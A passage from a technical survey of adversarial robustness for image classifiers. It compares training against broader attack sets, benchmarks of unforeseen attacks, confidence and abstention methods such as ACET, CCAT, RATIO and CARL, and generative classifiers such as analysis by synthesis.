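| Nothing | 89.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 90.1 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Warping | 77.1 | 2.9 | 65.3 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| JPEG | 84.8 | 21.0 | 0.3 | 74.8 | 1.8 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 56.6 | 41.0 | 46.1 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 37.5 | 4.6 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 55.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
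| Perceptual changes | 72.6 | 45.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 37.7 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Robustness carries over between some attacks, but often in only one direction. Training against ℓ2 changes gives 56.6% accuracy against the JPEG attack, while training against JPEG gives only 1.8% against ℓ2. Training against recolouring helps against almost no other attack. Perceptual training does much better than training against any single attack, with 32.5% in the "all five" column, but the resulting classifier mislabels more than a quarter of unaltered photographs.

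Perceptual training did not include these five attacks, but most of the images they produce were probably not far outside its range. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all photographs vulnerable to the ℓ2 or warping attack were also vulnerable to the perceptual one. The result shows that training on a wide set protects against narrower sets largely inside it. It is weaker evidence of protection against attacks outside the set. The network isn't safe even inside the set, as the 2.4% in the last column shows.

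The bird-or-bicycle attacker also has far more freedom than the one Laidlaw and colleagues study, which they deliberately limit to changes that people cannot see. That limit excludes stickers, new viewpoints and pictures of a different bird.

### Changes that a generator produces

A generator can make larger changes. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train one on pairs of images in which the second is an altered version of the first, such as the same scene in fog. The generator g takes a photograph x and a list of numbers z and returns an altered photograph. The allowed set is then

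$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \leq \epsilon \,\}$$

The attacker still searches a ball, but of generator inputs instead of pixel values, so projected gradient descent still works. During training, an encoder network compresses the changes between the original image x and the altered image into z, and the generator g learns to rebuild the altered image from x and z. Training also keeps the values of z close to a known distribution, so that a ball of moderate size covers most of them. Wong and Kolter prove that if this training succeeds well enough, the set of images generated from the ball contains a close approximation of each altered image.

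They learned a set from 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, including fog, blur and pixelation. Under attack at the largest radius, a network adversarially trained on this set labelled 55.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 43.4% for a network trained on random outputs of the generator and 17.8% for one trained directly on the corrupted photographs. The first two networks had an advantage because the attack used the same generator as their training.

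Wong and Kolter also tested the same three networks, without an attacker, on three corruptions that were not in the training data. The networks reached 89.9%, 89.6% and 85.0%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training. Variety clearly helped with these new corruptions, but searching for the worst case added only 0.3 points over random variety.

Pairs of photographs of the same scene solve the labelling problem because both show the same object. But someone has to collect the pairs, and the generator learns only the kinds of change they contain.

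*Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) avoids collecting pairs by using StyleGAN, a generator with two kinds of settings. Style settings control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, and noise settings control fine detail. The attack starts from a generated image and changes the settings in small steps to push the classifier's prediction towards the class it rates least likely. Training uses only images that the classifier gets wrong within ten steps, because longer searches tend to produce unrealistic pictures. Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 attack images, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the class the image was meant to show.

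On LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, generator training averaged 42.1% accuracy on attacks absent from training, compared with 36.5% for perceptual training and 13.0% for ℓ∞ training. These averages cover different attacks, because each leaves out the one that its own network trained on. On the three attacks that neither of the better two networks trained on (pixel changes, warping and recolouring), generator training averaged 46.5% and perceptual training 43.0%, so the advantage on the same attacks is 3.5 points rather than 5.6. Generator training also raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 88.9% to 89.5%, while perceptual training lowered it to 72.4%.

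One of their additional experiments comes closer to the bird-or-bicycle attacker. They trained classifiers on images that Song and colleagues' method generates from scratch. For handwritten digits, accuracy on such images rose from 12.8% to 84.5%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.5% to 98.2%. A classifier can evidently learn to handle many of the images one generator produces, but the experiment did not test whether this training protects it against a different generator.

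### Penalising features that move

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when success against a known attack should carry over to a wider, unknown one. They split a network into a part h, which computes features from the image, and a final part, which turns the features into class scores. Their measure of how far an attacker in a set N can move the features is the variation

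$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\max\left\{\, \|h(u) - h(v)\|_2 \,:\, u, v \in N(x) \,\right\}\right]$$

Let S be the set used in training and T a larger one that contains it, with $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the average worst-case loss over each. If the loss can change by at most c for each unit of movement in the features, then

$$L_T - L_S \leq c\, V(h, T)$$

This holds because the unaltered photograph belongs to both sets, so $L_S$ is at least the loss on unaltered photographs. An image in T has features no further from the photograph's than the largest movement in T, so its loss exceeds the photograph's by at most c times that movement.

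The developer does not know T and so cannot calculate V(h, T). Dai and colleagues instead add a penalty on V(h, S) to adversarial training. This assumes that small variation over S implies small variation over T, which depends on the network and the two sets. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the penalty raised a network's accuracy against a combination of attacks from 0.33% to 9.25%, so the attacker still succeeded on about nine photographs in ten.

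The assumption of small variation is very strong for unrestricted attacks. If T(x) contained every clear picture of the same class as x, all clear pictures of birds would need to have nearly the same features, and those features would need to differ from the features of bicycles. A network with such features would already have solved the classification problem. Dai and colleagues themselves expect the gap to be large, possibly infinite, when the attacker's changes are unlimited.

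### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

Comparing robustness to different attacks requires comparable strengths, since a faint snowfall is easier to resist than a blizzard. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced attacks that add fog, snow or wavy stripes to a photograph, or alter its JPEG encoding, and adjust the details to raise the classifier's loss. They calibrate each attack against networks trained specifically to resist it. For a network M and an attack A at six strengths $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_6$, the score is

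$$\text{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieves. A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate as the best network trained against that attack. Laidlaw and colleagues instead choose attack strengths at which people notice the different attacks about equally often.

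In a 2023 revision, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added eighteen new attacks and built the ImageNet-UA benchmark from them. Its main score is an average over a core group of attacks.

Architecture also affects how well robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first stage of standard networks with several convolutional layers and trained the modified networks against ℓ∞ changes. The new first stage improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and the gains were larger against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which the training had left out. All three kinds of attack are bounded by a norm, so the result doesn't establish the same gain for larger changes to a picture's content.

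A classifier can have high average accuracy over a fixed set of attacks and still fail against an attacker who chooses among them. If each of five attacks fools it on a different fifth of the photographs, its average accuracy is 80%, but an attacker who picks the right attack for each photograph always succeeds. The gap is smaller for the perceptually trained ImageNet network. Its accuracy averages 46.4% over the five attacks it hadn't trained on and falls to 32.5% when the attacker picks the best of the five for each photograph. Under the perceptual attack, its accuracy is 2.4%.

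Even the worst result from a fixed collection of attacks may be too optimistic. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard collection, AutoAttack, does not measure how close its result is to the true worst case. Rankings of defences also depend on how much an attack may change the image. When they varied that limit for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. They propose combining attacks from a larger pool and reporting accuracy over a range of limits. This gives a tighter estimate of worst-case accuracy, but an attack outside the pool could still lower it.

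### More computation and more data

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines how far larger networks and more images can improve adversarial training. It measures how accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 depends on the size of the network and on the amount and quality of artificial training images, then fits curves to predict the effect of further growth. The best network reached 74%, three points above the previous record. The curves predict slow improvement that levels off at about 90%, and the paper concludes that scaling alone is an impractical way to go far beyond 74%.

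Part of this ceiling comes from the test, because some attacked images no longer show their original class, even though no pixel value has changed by more than 8. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Unanimous judges would discard most images that no longer show their original class, so the 90% ceiling does not limit what a bird-or-bicycle classifier can achieve. The gap between 74% and 90% is harder to attribute to the test, since people can still recognise the images that account for it.

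Larger collections of ordinary photographs have helped much more with ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered but difficult photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They collected photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from the internet, removed those that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly, and checked the rest by hand, which left 7,500. DenseNet-121, another ordinary network of the time, labelled only about 2% of these correctly, so the mistakes were not peculiar to ResNet-50.

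CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, scored 77.1% in 2021 on ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because an earlier network misclassified them. Google's CoCa scored 90.2% in 2022. Neither model's training included adversarial examples, so broad data alone removed most of the mistakes that earlier networks had made on these photos.

The rise from 2% to 90% shows progress in recognising objects in unusual settings. But the photographs were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and a newer model makes different mistakes. Repeating the selection with CoCa would produce a new test set on which CoCa scored zero. CoCa's errors on the old set would supply several hundred photographs for the new one, although some may have doubtful labels.

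Using more computation when a model answers may also help. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI found that the company's o1 reasoning models resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, with some exceptions. Most of the tests used text, but one used Attack-Bard, a set of photographs altered to fool other image models. Those photographs were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could optimise new images against the reasoning model itself would be a harder test.

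## Training experiments: low confidence away from the classes

A network trained against a wider set of attacks must still label every picture in that set correctly. When the classifier may abstain, developers can set a less demanding goal of high confidence on ordinary photographs of the chosen classes and low confidence on everything else. The classifier would then abstain on a bird in bizarre colours because its confidence would fall below the threshold. Networks do not behave this way by default, so developers have to train them to.

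### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a very common kind of network makes high-confidence predictions far from its training data. The network is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with straight edges. Inside each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

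Now multiply every pixel value of an input x by a factor α and let α grow. The input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave a region and come back to it, and since there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on the score of class k is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ holds that region's weights for class k and $a_k$ is the constant. The gap between two scores now grows steadily with α, and softmax depends only on the gaps. Suppose there are two classes, the gap is 0.5 and the constants are zero. The confidence is 62%. Scaling the input by ten makes the gap 5 and the confidence 99.3%. For almost every starting input, confidence approaches 100% as α grows, whatever the input shows. The proof only requires that no two classes have identical weights within a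 region, which would be very odd in a trained network.

A rejection threshold does not help, because scaling the input enough will raise the confidence above any threshold below 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard way to correct overconfidence, does not help either, because the input can be scaled further. Radial basis function networks, an older design, avoid this flaw because their scores fade with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues also prove that these networks give all classes nearly equal confidence far from the data.

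The theorem suggests a risk for images but doesn't prove it, because pixel values have a maximum. If they run from 0 to 1 and the brightest pixel is at 0.5, the image can only double in brightness. In the example, doubling raises the gap to 1 and the confidence to 73%. Hein and colleagues therefore tested valid images by scaling up random noise until ordinary networks were 99.9% confident, then moving the pixel values back into the permitted range. On four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images.

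### Training on noise

The obvious remedy is to add noise images to the training data and teach the network to give every class the same confidence on them. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch from noise, either random pixel values or training photographs with their pixels shuffled, and blurred the result. They then went a step further with adversarial confidence enhanced training, or ACET, which applies the idea of adversarial training to the noise:

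$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{noise}}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \max_k\; \log s_k(u)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on photographs. For the second, an attacker searches a norm ball around a noise image z for the image u on which the network is most confident in any class, and training lowers that confidence. The weight λ sets how much the second term matters.

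The table shows the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible.

| Images | Ordinary training | Noise without attacks | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographed digits (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
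| Photographs from other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

Training on plain noise protects against plain noise but against almost no images near it. ACET also protects against those nearby images, without reducing accuracy on ordinary photographs. It also lowers confidence on attacked photographs, although these were not used in training.

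The CIFAR-100 row is worrying because neither method changed the average confidence on photographs of unfamiliar things by even half a point. The low confidence on noise carried over to pictures that look very different from the training photographs, but not to pictures with a similar structure. A strange picture of a bicycle is much more like a photograph than like noise, so these methods may not lower confidence on it.

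### Confidence that falls with distance

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, start from the photographs instead. Ordinary adversarial training demands high confidence in the right class all the way to the edge of the norm ball and makes no demand beyond it. They suspect that this is why adversarial examples often lie just outside. A network cannot sensibly extend "certainly a bird" in every direction for ever, but it can extend "not sure". Their method, CCAT for short, teaches the network to become unsure before it reaches the edge:

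1. Take a batch of labelled photographs and leave half of them unaltered, with their ordinary labels.
2. For each photograph x in the other half, with class y, search the norm ball for the change that gives the highest confidence in any one wrong class:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\; \max_{k \neq y}\; s_k(x+\delta)$$

3. Measure how far the change went, as a share of the radius ε, and compute

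$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

4. Replace the label with a blend of the true class and an equal share for each of the K classes, where $e_y$ stands for 100% on class y:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\, e_y + (1-\lambda(\delta))\,\frac{1}{K}$$

5. Adjust the weights so that the network's confidences move towards these targets on the altered half and towards the ordinary labels on the other half.

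The attack in step 2 concentrates confidence in one wrong class, because an attacker has to do this to get past a classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold. The usual attack minimizes confidence in the true class. It can succeed by spreading confidence evenly over the wrong classes, but a classifier with a threshold would reject the resulting image.

The exponent ρ controls how quickly the target confidence drops as the change to the image grows, and Stutz and colleagues set it to 10. With two classes and a change one tenth the size of the radius, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The target for the true class is then 0.35 + 0.65/2, or about 0.67. At half the radius, λ is only 0.001 and the target is almost 50:50. So the network should have full confidence on the unchanged photograph and lose most of it within a short distance.

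After training, Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that the classifier accepts 99% of the unaltered photographs it classifies correctly. They don't use attacked images to set it. On SVHN, the threshold was a confidence of about 0.6.

The blended target also helps when norm balls are large enough to contain a picture of another class. Stutz and colleagues analyse the smallest such case, two inputs of different classes exactly ε apart. If one input makes up 20% of the data, ordinary adversarial training has an error rate of at least 20%. CCAT can classify both inputs correctly because its target at distance ε is split equally between the classes, and the unaltered examples in the batch push the prediction towards the correct class.

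### Results on attacks outside the training set

Stutz and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03, about 8 out of 255, and then tried other attacks. For each photograph they kept the most damaging result from up to seven attack methods with many restarts. The table counts only photographs for which the attacker can get some version accepted, and gives the share of these for which an accepted version has a wrong label. If 80 photographs out of 100 count, and 20 of them have an accepted version with a wrong label, the error is 25%. Both networks may reject images, and both were trained on half unaltered and half attacked photographs.

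| What the attacker changes | SVHN, ordinary adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 2.1% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| All pixels, up to 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| All pixels, up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Pixels within an ℓ2 limit of 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
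| Pixels within an ℓ1 limit of 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| A three-pixel frame around the picture | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

On SVHN, CCAT does better than ordinary adversarial training in every row, often by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, it clearly helps against the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, though they still succeed more than half the time. It is slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training on the attack both networks trained against, and hardly better when the changes are twice as large. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Stutz and colleagues tested on a much bigger network, had lower error rates than CCAT on both sizes of ℓ∞ change (43.5% and 81.0%) but higher error rates on all the other attacks.

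Stutz and colleagues also tested distal adversarial examples, which are random noise images altered within a small ball to raise the network's confidence. Networks with ordinary adversarial training accepted 86.3% of these on SVHN and 75.0% on CIFAR-10, while networks trained with CCAT accepted none. This is the paper's most impressive result, but it is the least relevant to classifying birds and bicycles because judges would not see a bird or a bicycle in static.

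This threshold rejects only about 1% of the ordinary photographs the network gets right, while the bird-or-bicycle rules let a classifier reject up to a fifth of ordinary photographs. Stutz and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds that rejected 2% or 5%, but the results improved only slightly, so many of the remaining errors evidently have quite high confidence.

### A stronger attack

The attacks may not have found all of CCAT's errors. On SVHN, the best single attack run gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, but the combined worst case over 84 runs was 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the wide gap as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack, but one would also expect it if each run missed many errors. CCAT pushes the network's output towards equal probabilities for all classes near the edge of the ball, which leaves gradient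 attacks little slope to follow.

The second reading has held up better. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, measured the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered and for which no permitted change produces an accepted wrong label. With a stronger adaptive attack, CCAT's score against attacks not used in training fell from 62.3% to 9.1% on SVHN and from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it fell only from 85.3% to 75.5%. The errors in the table above are therefore minimum figures, and for photographs the true ones are probably much higher. (Not everyone noticed. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023), published a few months later, still describes CCAT as reliably rejecting altered inputs.)

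Chen and colleagues separately object that CCAT abstains too readily. For 99.3% of MNIST test digits, it rejects at least one version in which no pixel has changed by more than 0.02. This follows from CCAT's design, which already lowers the target for the true digit to 55% at a change of 0.02, a fifteenth of the training radius. The bird-or-bicycle rules do not penalise such rejections. However, a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a human to step in, so Chen and colleagues penalise rejections, most heavily for the smallest changes. On CIFAR-10, their method lowered the combined loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

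### Adding photographs of other things

Noise taught ACET's networks nothing about unfamiliar objects, so a natural next step is to use photographs of unfamiliar objects. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, do this in a method called RATIO, which runs adversarial training on two sets of images at once:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \leq \epsilon_i} L(\theta,z,y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_2 \leq \epsilon_o} L(\theta,z,u)\right]$$

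B is a large collection of background images, and u is the target that assigns every class equal probability. The network must predict the right label around photographs of the known classes and keep its confidence low around background images. For CIFAR-10, the background images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web.

The last two columns below give the chance that a classifier is more confident about a random CIFAR-10 photograph than about a random out-of-distribution image, here one from another dataset. The first of these columns uses unaltered out-of-distribution images, and the second uses ones that an attacker has altered to raise the classifier's confidence. Random guessing would score 50%.

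| Training on CIFAR-10 | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attacked | Ranks foreign images lower | Same, foreign images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Background images, no attacks | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% |
| ACET with background images | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| Adversarial training | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

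Adversarial training on the known classes alone leaves the network badly overconfident on attacked images from outside those classes. RATIO removes most of this overconfidence and, more surprisingly, also makes the network more accurate on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. Augustin and colleagues attribute the accuracy gain to the extra training images, which teach the network that irrelevant patterns should not affect its confidence. RATIO was also easier to train than ACET, which sometimes failed to train.

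Even so, at 84.3%, the attacked foreign image gets the higher confidence in about one pair in six. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, RATIO scored only 54.5%, little better than guessing. A task with two very different classes should be easier, but Augustin and colleagues did not test one.

The RATIO paper also reports an experiment that tests more directly which images a network confidently assigns to a class. The experiment started with an unrelated image and altered it step by step to raise the network's confidence in a class. With RATIO, confidence tended to become high only after features of the class had appeared, such as pointed ears for a cat or wheels for a car. Adversarial training produced similar features, but the network was already confident when they were faint. The RATIO result is encouraging, because a network that confidently labeled images "bird" only when they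 looked like birds would meet the goal. But the evidence is the researchers' own inspection of the images, and having some bird features is a much weaker condition than being a bird, since an image might gain a beak and some feathery texture while every judge still sees a bicycle.

### Learning when to abstain

A confidence threshold makes one number do two jobs, since it has to reflect both how well the best class fits and whether the network should answer at all. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, give abstention an output of its own. Their method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning or CARL, adds an extra class a, and the classifier abstains when a has the highest score. On an attacked image x̃ of class y, one version of their loss is

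$$\ell(\tilde{x}, y) = -\log\left(s_y(\tilde{x}) + s_a(\tilde{x})\right)$$

This loss is small when the network puts nearly all its confidence on the true class and abstention combined. For an attacked image of a bird, the loss is about 0.05 if the network puts 5% on bird, 90% on abstaining and 5% on bicycle, but 3.0 if it puts 95% on bicycle. On unaltered photographs only the true class counts, so abstaining raises the loss. A weight λ sets the balance between the losses on attacked and unaltered images.

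When a classifier can abstain, a successful attack must make a wrong class score higher than both the true class and abstention. Laidlaw and Feizi built six such attacks. During training, they chose at random among several of them, because networks trained against one attack tended to be weak against another.

For comparison they used a simple rule on top of an adversarially trained network: abstain whenever the image lies within some distance γ of the boundary between classes. Increasing γ catches more attacked images and loses more ordinary ones. If F(r) is the share of ordinary images that are either misclassified or closer than r to the boundary, then

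$$\text{errors and abstentions on ordinary images} = F(\gamma), \qquad \text{errors under attack} \leq F(\epsilon - \gamma)$$

When γ is half the attack radius ε, both are at most F(ε/2). This is the converse of Tramèr's reduction, which turns robust abstention back into classification at half the radius. Measuring the exact distance to the boundary is impractical for a neural network, so the rule estimates it by running an attack on each incoming image, which is slow.

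The results below are for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 out of 255.

| Method | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Wrong and accepted under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Distance rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Distance rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
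| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

These CARL rows use a second version of the loss, which multiplies −log s_y by −log s_a and gives similar results. Laidlaw and Feizi say that CARL consistently outperforms the distance rule. At matching settings on CIFAR-10, CARL is about one to three points more accurate, with almost the same error under attack. The comparison may be a little unfair to CARL, which faced all six attacks while the distance rule faced one. CARL is clearly better at avoiding mistakes on ordinary photographs, and in all three settings shown it abstained on at least 99.9% of pure noise, which it was not trained on.

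Abstaining more often makes CARL much safer, unlike raising the threshold in CCAT, but it means rejecting more ordinary photographs than the bird-or-bicycle rules allow. Of the eight CARL settings that Laidlaw and Feizi tested, only two gave a label to at least 80% of ordinary photographs, and in both an attacker could still cause an accepted mistake on about half. Two classes would be easier than ten, and these networks date from 2019, but the error rates are far from zero even though the attacks stayed inside a small norm ball.

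### Work since then

Putting a confidence threshold on the most robust network available can backfire. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many recent kinds of adversarial training under the same conditions. Several methods made networks more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their own answers by confidence, so fewer of the mistakes had low confidence. A threshold then rejects correct answers and lets mistakes through. Leaderboards mostly report accuracy under attack, which doesn't reveal this problem.

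Their alternative has the network output an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each class, from which it computes

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

With 18 units of evidence for bird and none for bicycle, the probability of bird is 19/20, or 95%. With no evidence for either class, it is 50%. The classifier abstains if the probabilities are too evenly spread. The training attack searches a norm ball for the change that most distorts log α, and training penalises that distortion.

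This method is designed to keep the evidence stable across the ball, which is almost the reverse of CCAT, where confidence is meant to fall. Sournac and colleagues report a better balance of robustness and reliable uncertainty than earlier methods, but they too tested only norm-ball attacks and common image corruptions. *Learning to Verify* (2026) questions whether a single confidence score is enough and argues for checking an answer against the behaviour of several complementary models.

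### Strange members of the chosen classes

If a developer trained a bird-or-bicycle classifier with all of these methods, the training loss would cover photographs of birds and bicycles, and the norm balls around those photographs, noise images and background images. A picture of a bicycle with an unusual viewpoint, colours and background is not close to any of the photographs. It isn't close to the background images either if the developer chose them to show neither class. The loss doesn't cover such a picture, so the classifier could confidently label it "bird" without being penalized in training.

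The methods therefore depend on low confidence spreading to images that training did not cover. It sometimes does, as when Stutz and colleagues gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7. CCAT's confidence dropped quickly between the two digits, while the confidence of a classifier with ordinary adversarial training stayed high throughout. But ACET's low confidence on noise did not spread to CIFAR-100 photographs at all, and a frame three pixels wide got past CCAT on most CIFAR-10 pictures.

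A classifier can reject most of the image space and still have this gap, because nearly all possible images are static. An attacker who starts from a photograph of a bicycle and uses an image generator to raise the confidence in "bird" searches the small part of the space that is not static. Proven bounds on confidence leave the same gap if they cover only balls around background images.

Low-confidence training has one advantage for closing the gap, which is that nobody has to say what each strange picture shows, as they would when training for correct labels. A developer could generate thousands of distorted birds and bicycles and give them all the equal-split target. A few mislabelled or ambiguous pictures would do little harm, since the worst outcome is an unnecessary abstention. ACET, CCAT, RATIO and CARL did not try this, because their training attacks all stay within norm balls. The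 experiments with generators in training used larger changes, but they always trained the classifier to give the correct label. Combining generators with low-confidence training would extend low confidence to many more strange pictures, though only to the kinds that the developer's generator can produce.

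## Training experiments: classifiers that model how each class looks

An ordinary classifier learns to tell classes apart. If wheels are enough to separate the training photographs, it can use wheels alone, without learning what a bird looks like. A generative classifier instead learns a probability distribution over images for each class and compares how probable a picture is under each distribution.

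Write p(x | y) for the probability that the model of class y assigns to image x, and p(y) for how common the class is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_k p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}$$

This approach seems well suited to an attacker who may submit any image. A good model of birds should assign a very low probability to a picture of a bicycle, whether it came from a camera or an image generator. The formula doesn't involve the distance to a known photograph, and the developer doesn't have to guess which attack to train against.

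Like softmax, Bayes' rule always divides 100% among the classes, so its probabilities don't show when the classifier should abstain. Suppose that ordinary photographs have log-likelihoods (the natural logarithm of p(x | y)) of around −5,000, and a strange picture has −9,000 for bird and −9,010 for bicycle. The picture is far less probable than an ordinary photograph under both models, yet Bayes' rule gives bird a probability of 99.995%. The classifier therefore also needs a threshold on p(x | y) itself, and should abstain when no class reaches it.

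### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built such a classifier, called analysis by synthesis or ABS. They trained one generator $G_y$ per digit, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image of that digit. To classify a picture x, ABS searches for the z that explains it best under each class:

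$$\ell_y(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - D(z) \right] + \text{constant}$$

The first term penalises differences between the picture and its imitation, with a weight set by σ, and D(z) penalises unusual values of z. In effect, the generator for 3 produces the 3 most like the picture, the generator for 8 produces the most similar 8, and the classifier picks the digit with the better imitation. For each class, the search tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

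ABS then computes its confidence with a modified softmax:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}$$

Here α is a scaling factor. When every imitation is poor, the exponentials are tiny compared with the constant η, and each of the ten digits gets a probability of about 10%.

The table shows accuracy when the attacker uses whichever of many attacks works best on each digit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The adversarially trained network is the one by Mądry and colleagues. The last column shows a version of ABS that first rounds each pixel to black or white.

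| Permitted change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | ABS | ABS with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Euclidean distance up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| Up to 12 pixels by any amount | 19% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS did well against two kinds of change without training on any attack, but it almost completely failed against the third. Rounding corrects most of that failure. Much of the improvement comes from the rounding itself, since an ordinary network with the same rounding reached 64%.

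These results all concern inputs within norm balls. Schott and colleagues also ran one test outside them, trying to alter random noise until a classifier had 90% confidence in a chosen digit. They succeeded against the ordinary and adversarially trained networks but not against ABS. Like CCAT's success on altered noise, this is little evidence of how a classifier handles strange but recognisable digits.

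Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack specifically for ABS, but they concede that it may still have an unfair advantage because attackers cannot easily follow gradients through its search for z. The method also did not extend easily to photographs, and a preliminary version labelled only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

### Classifying by denoising error

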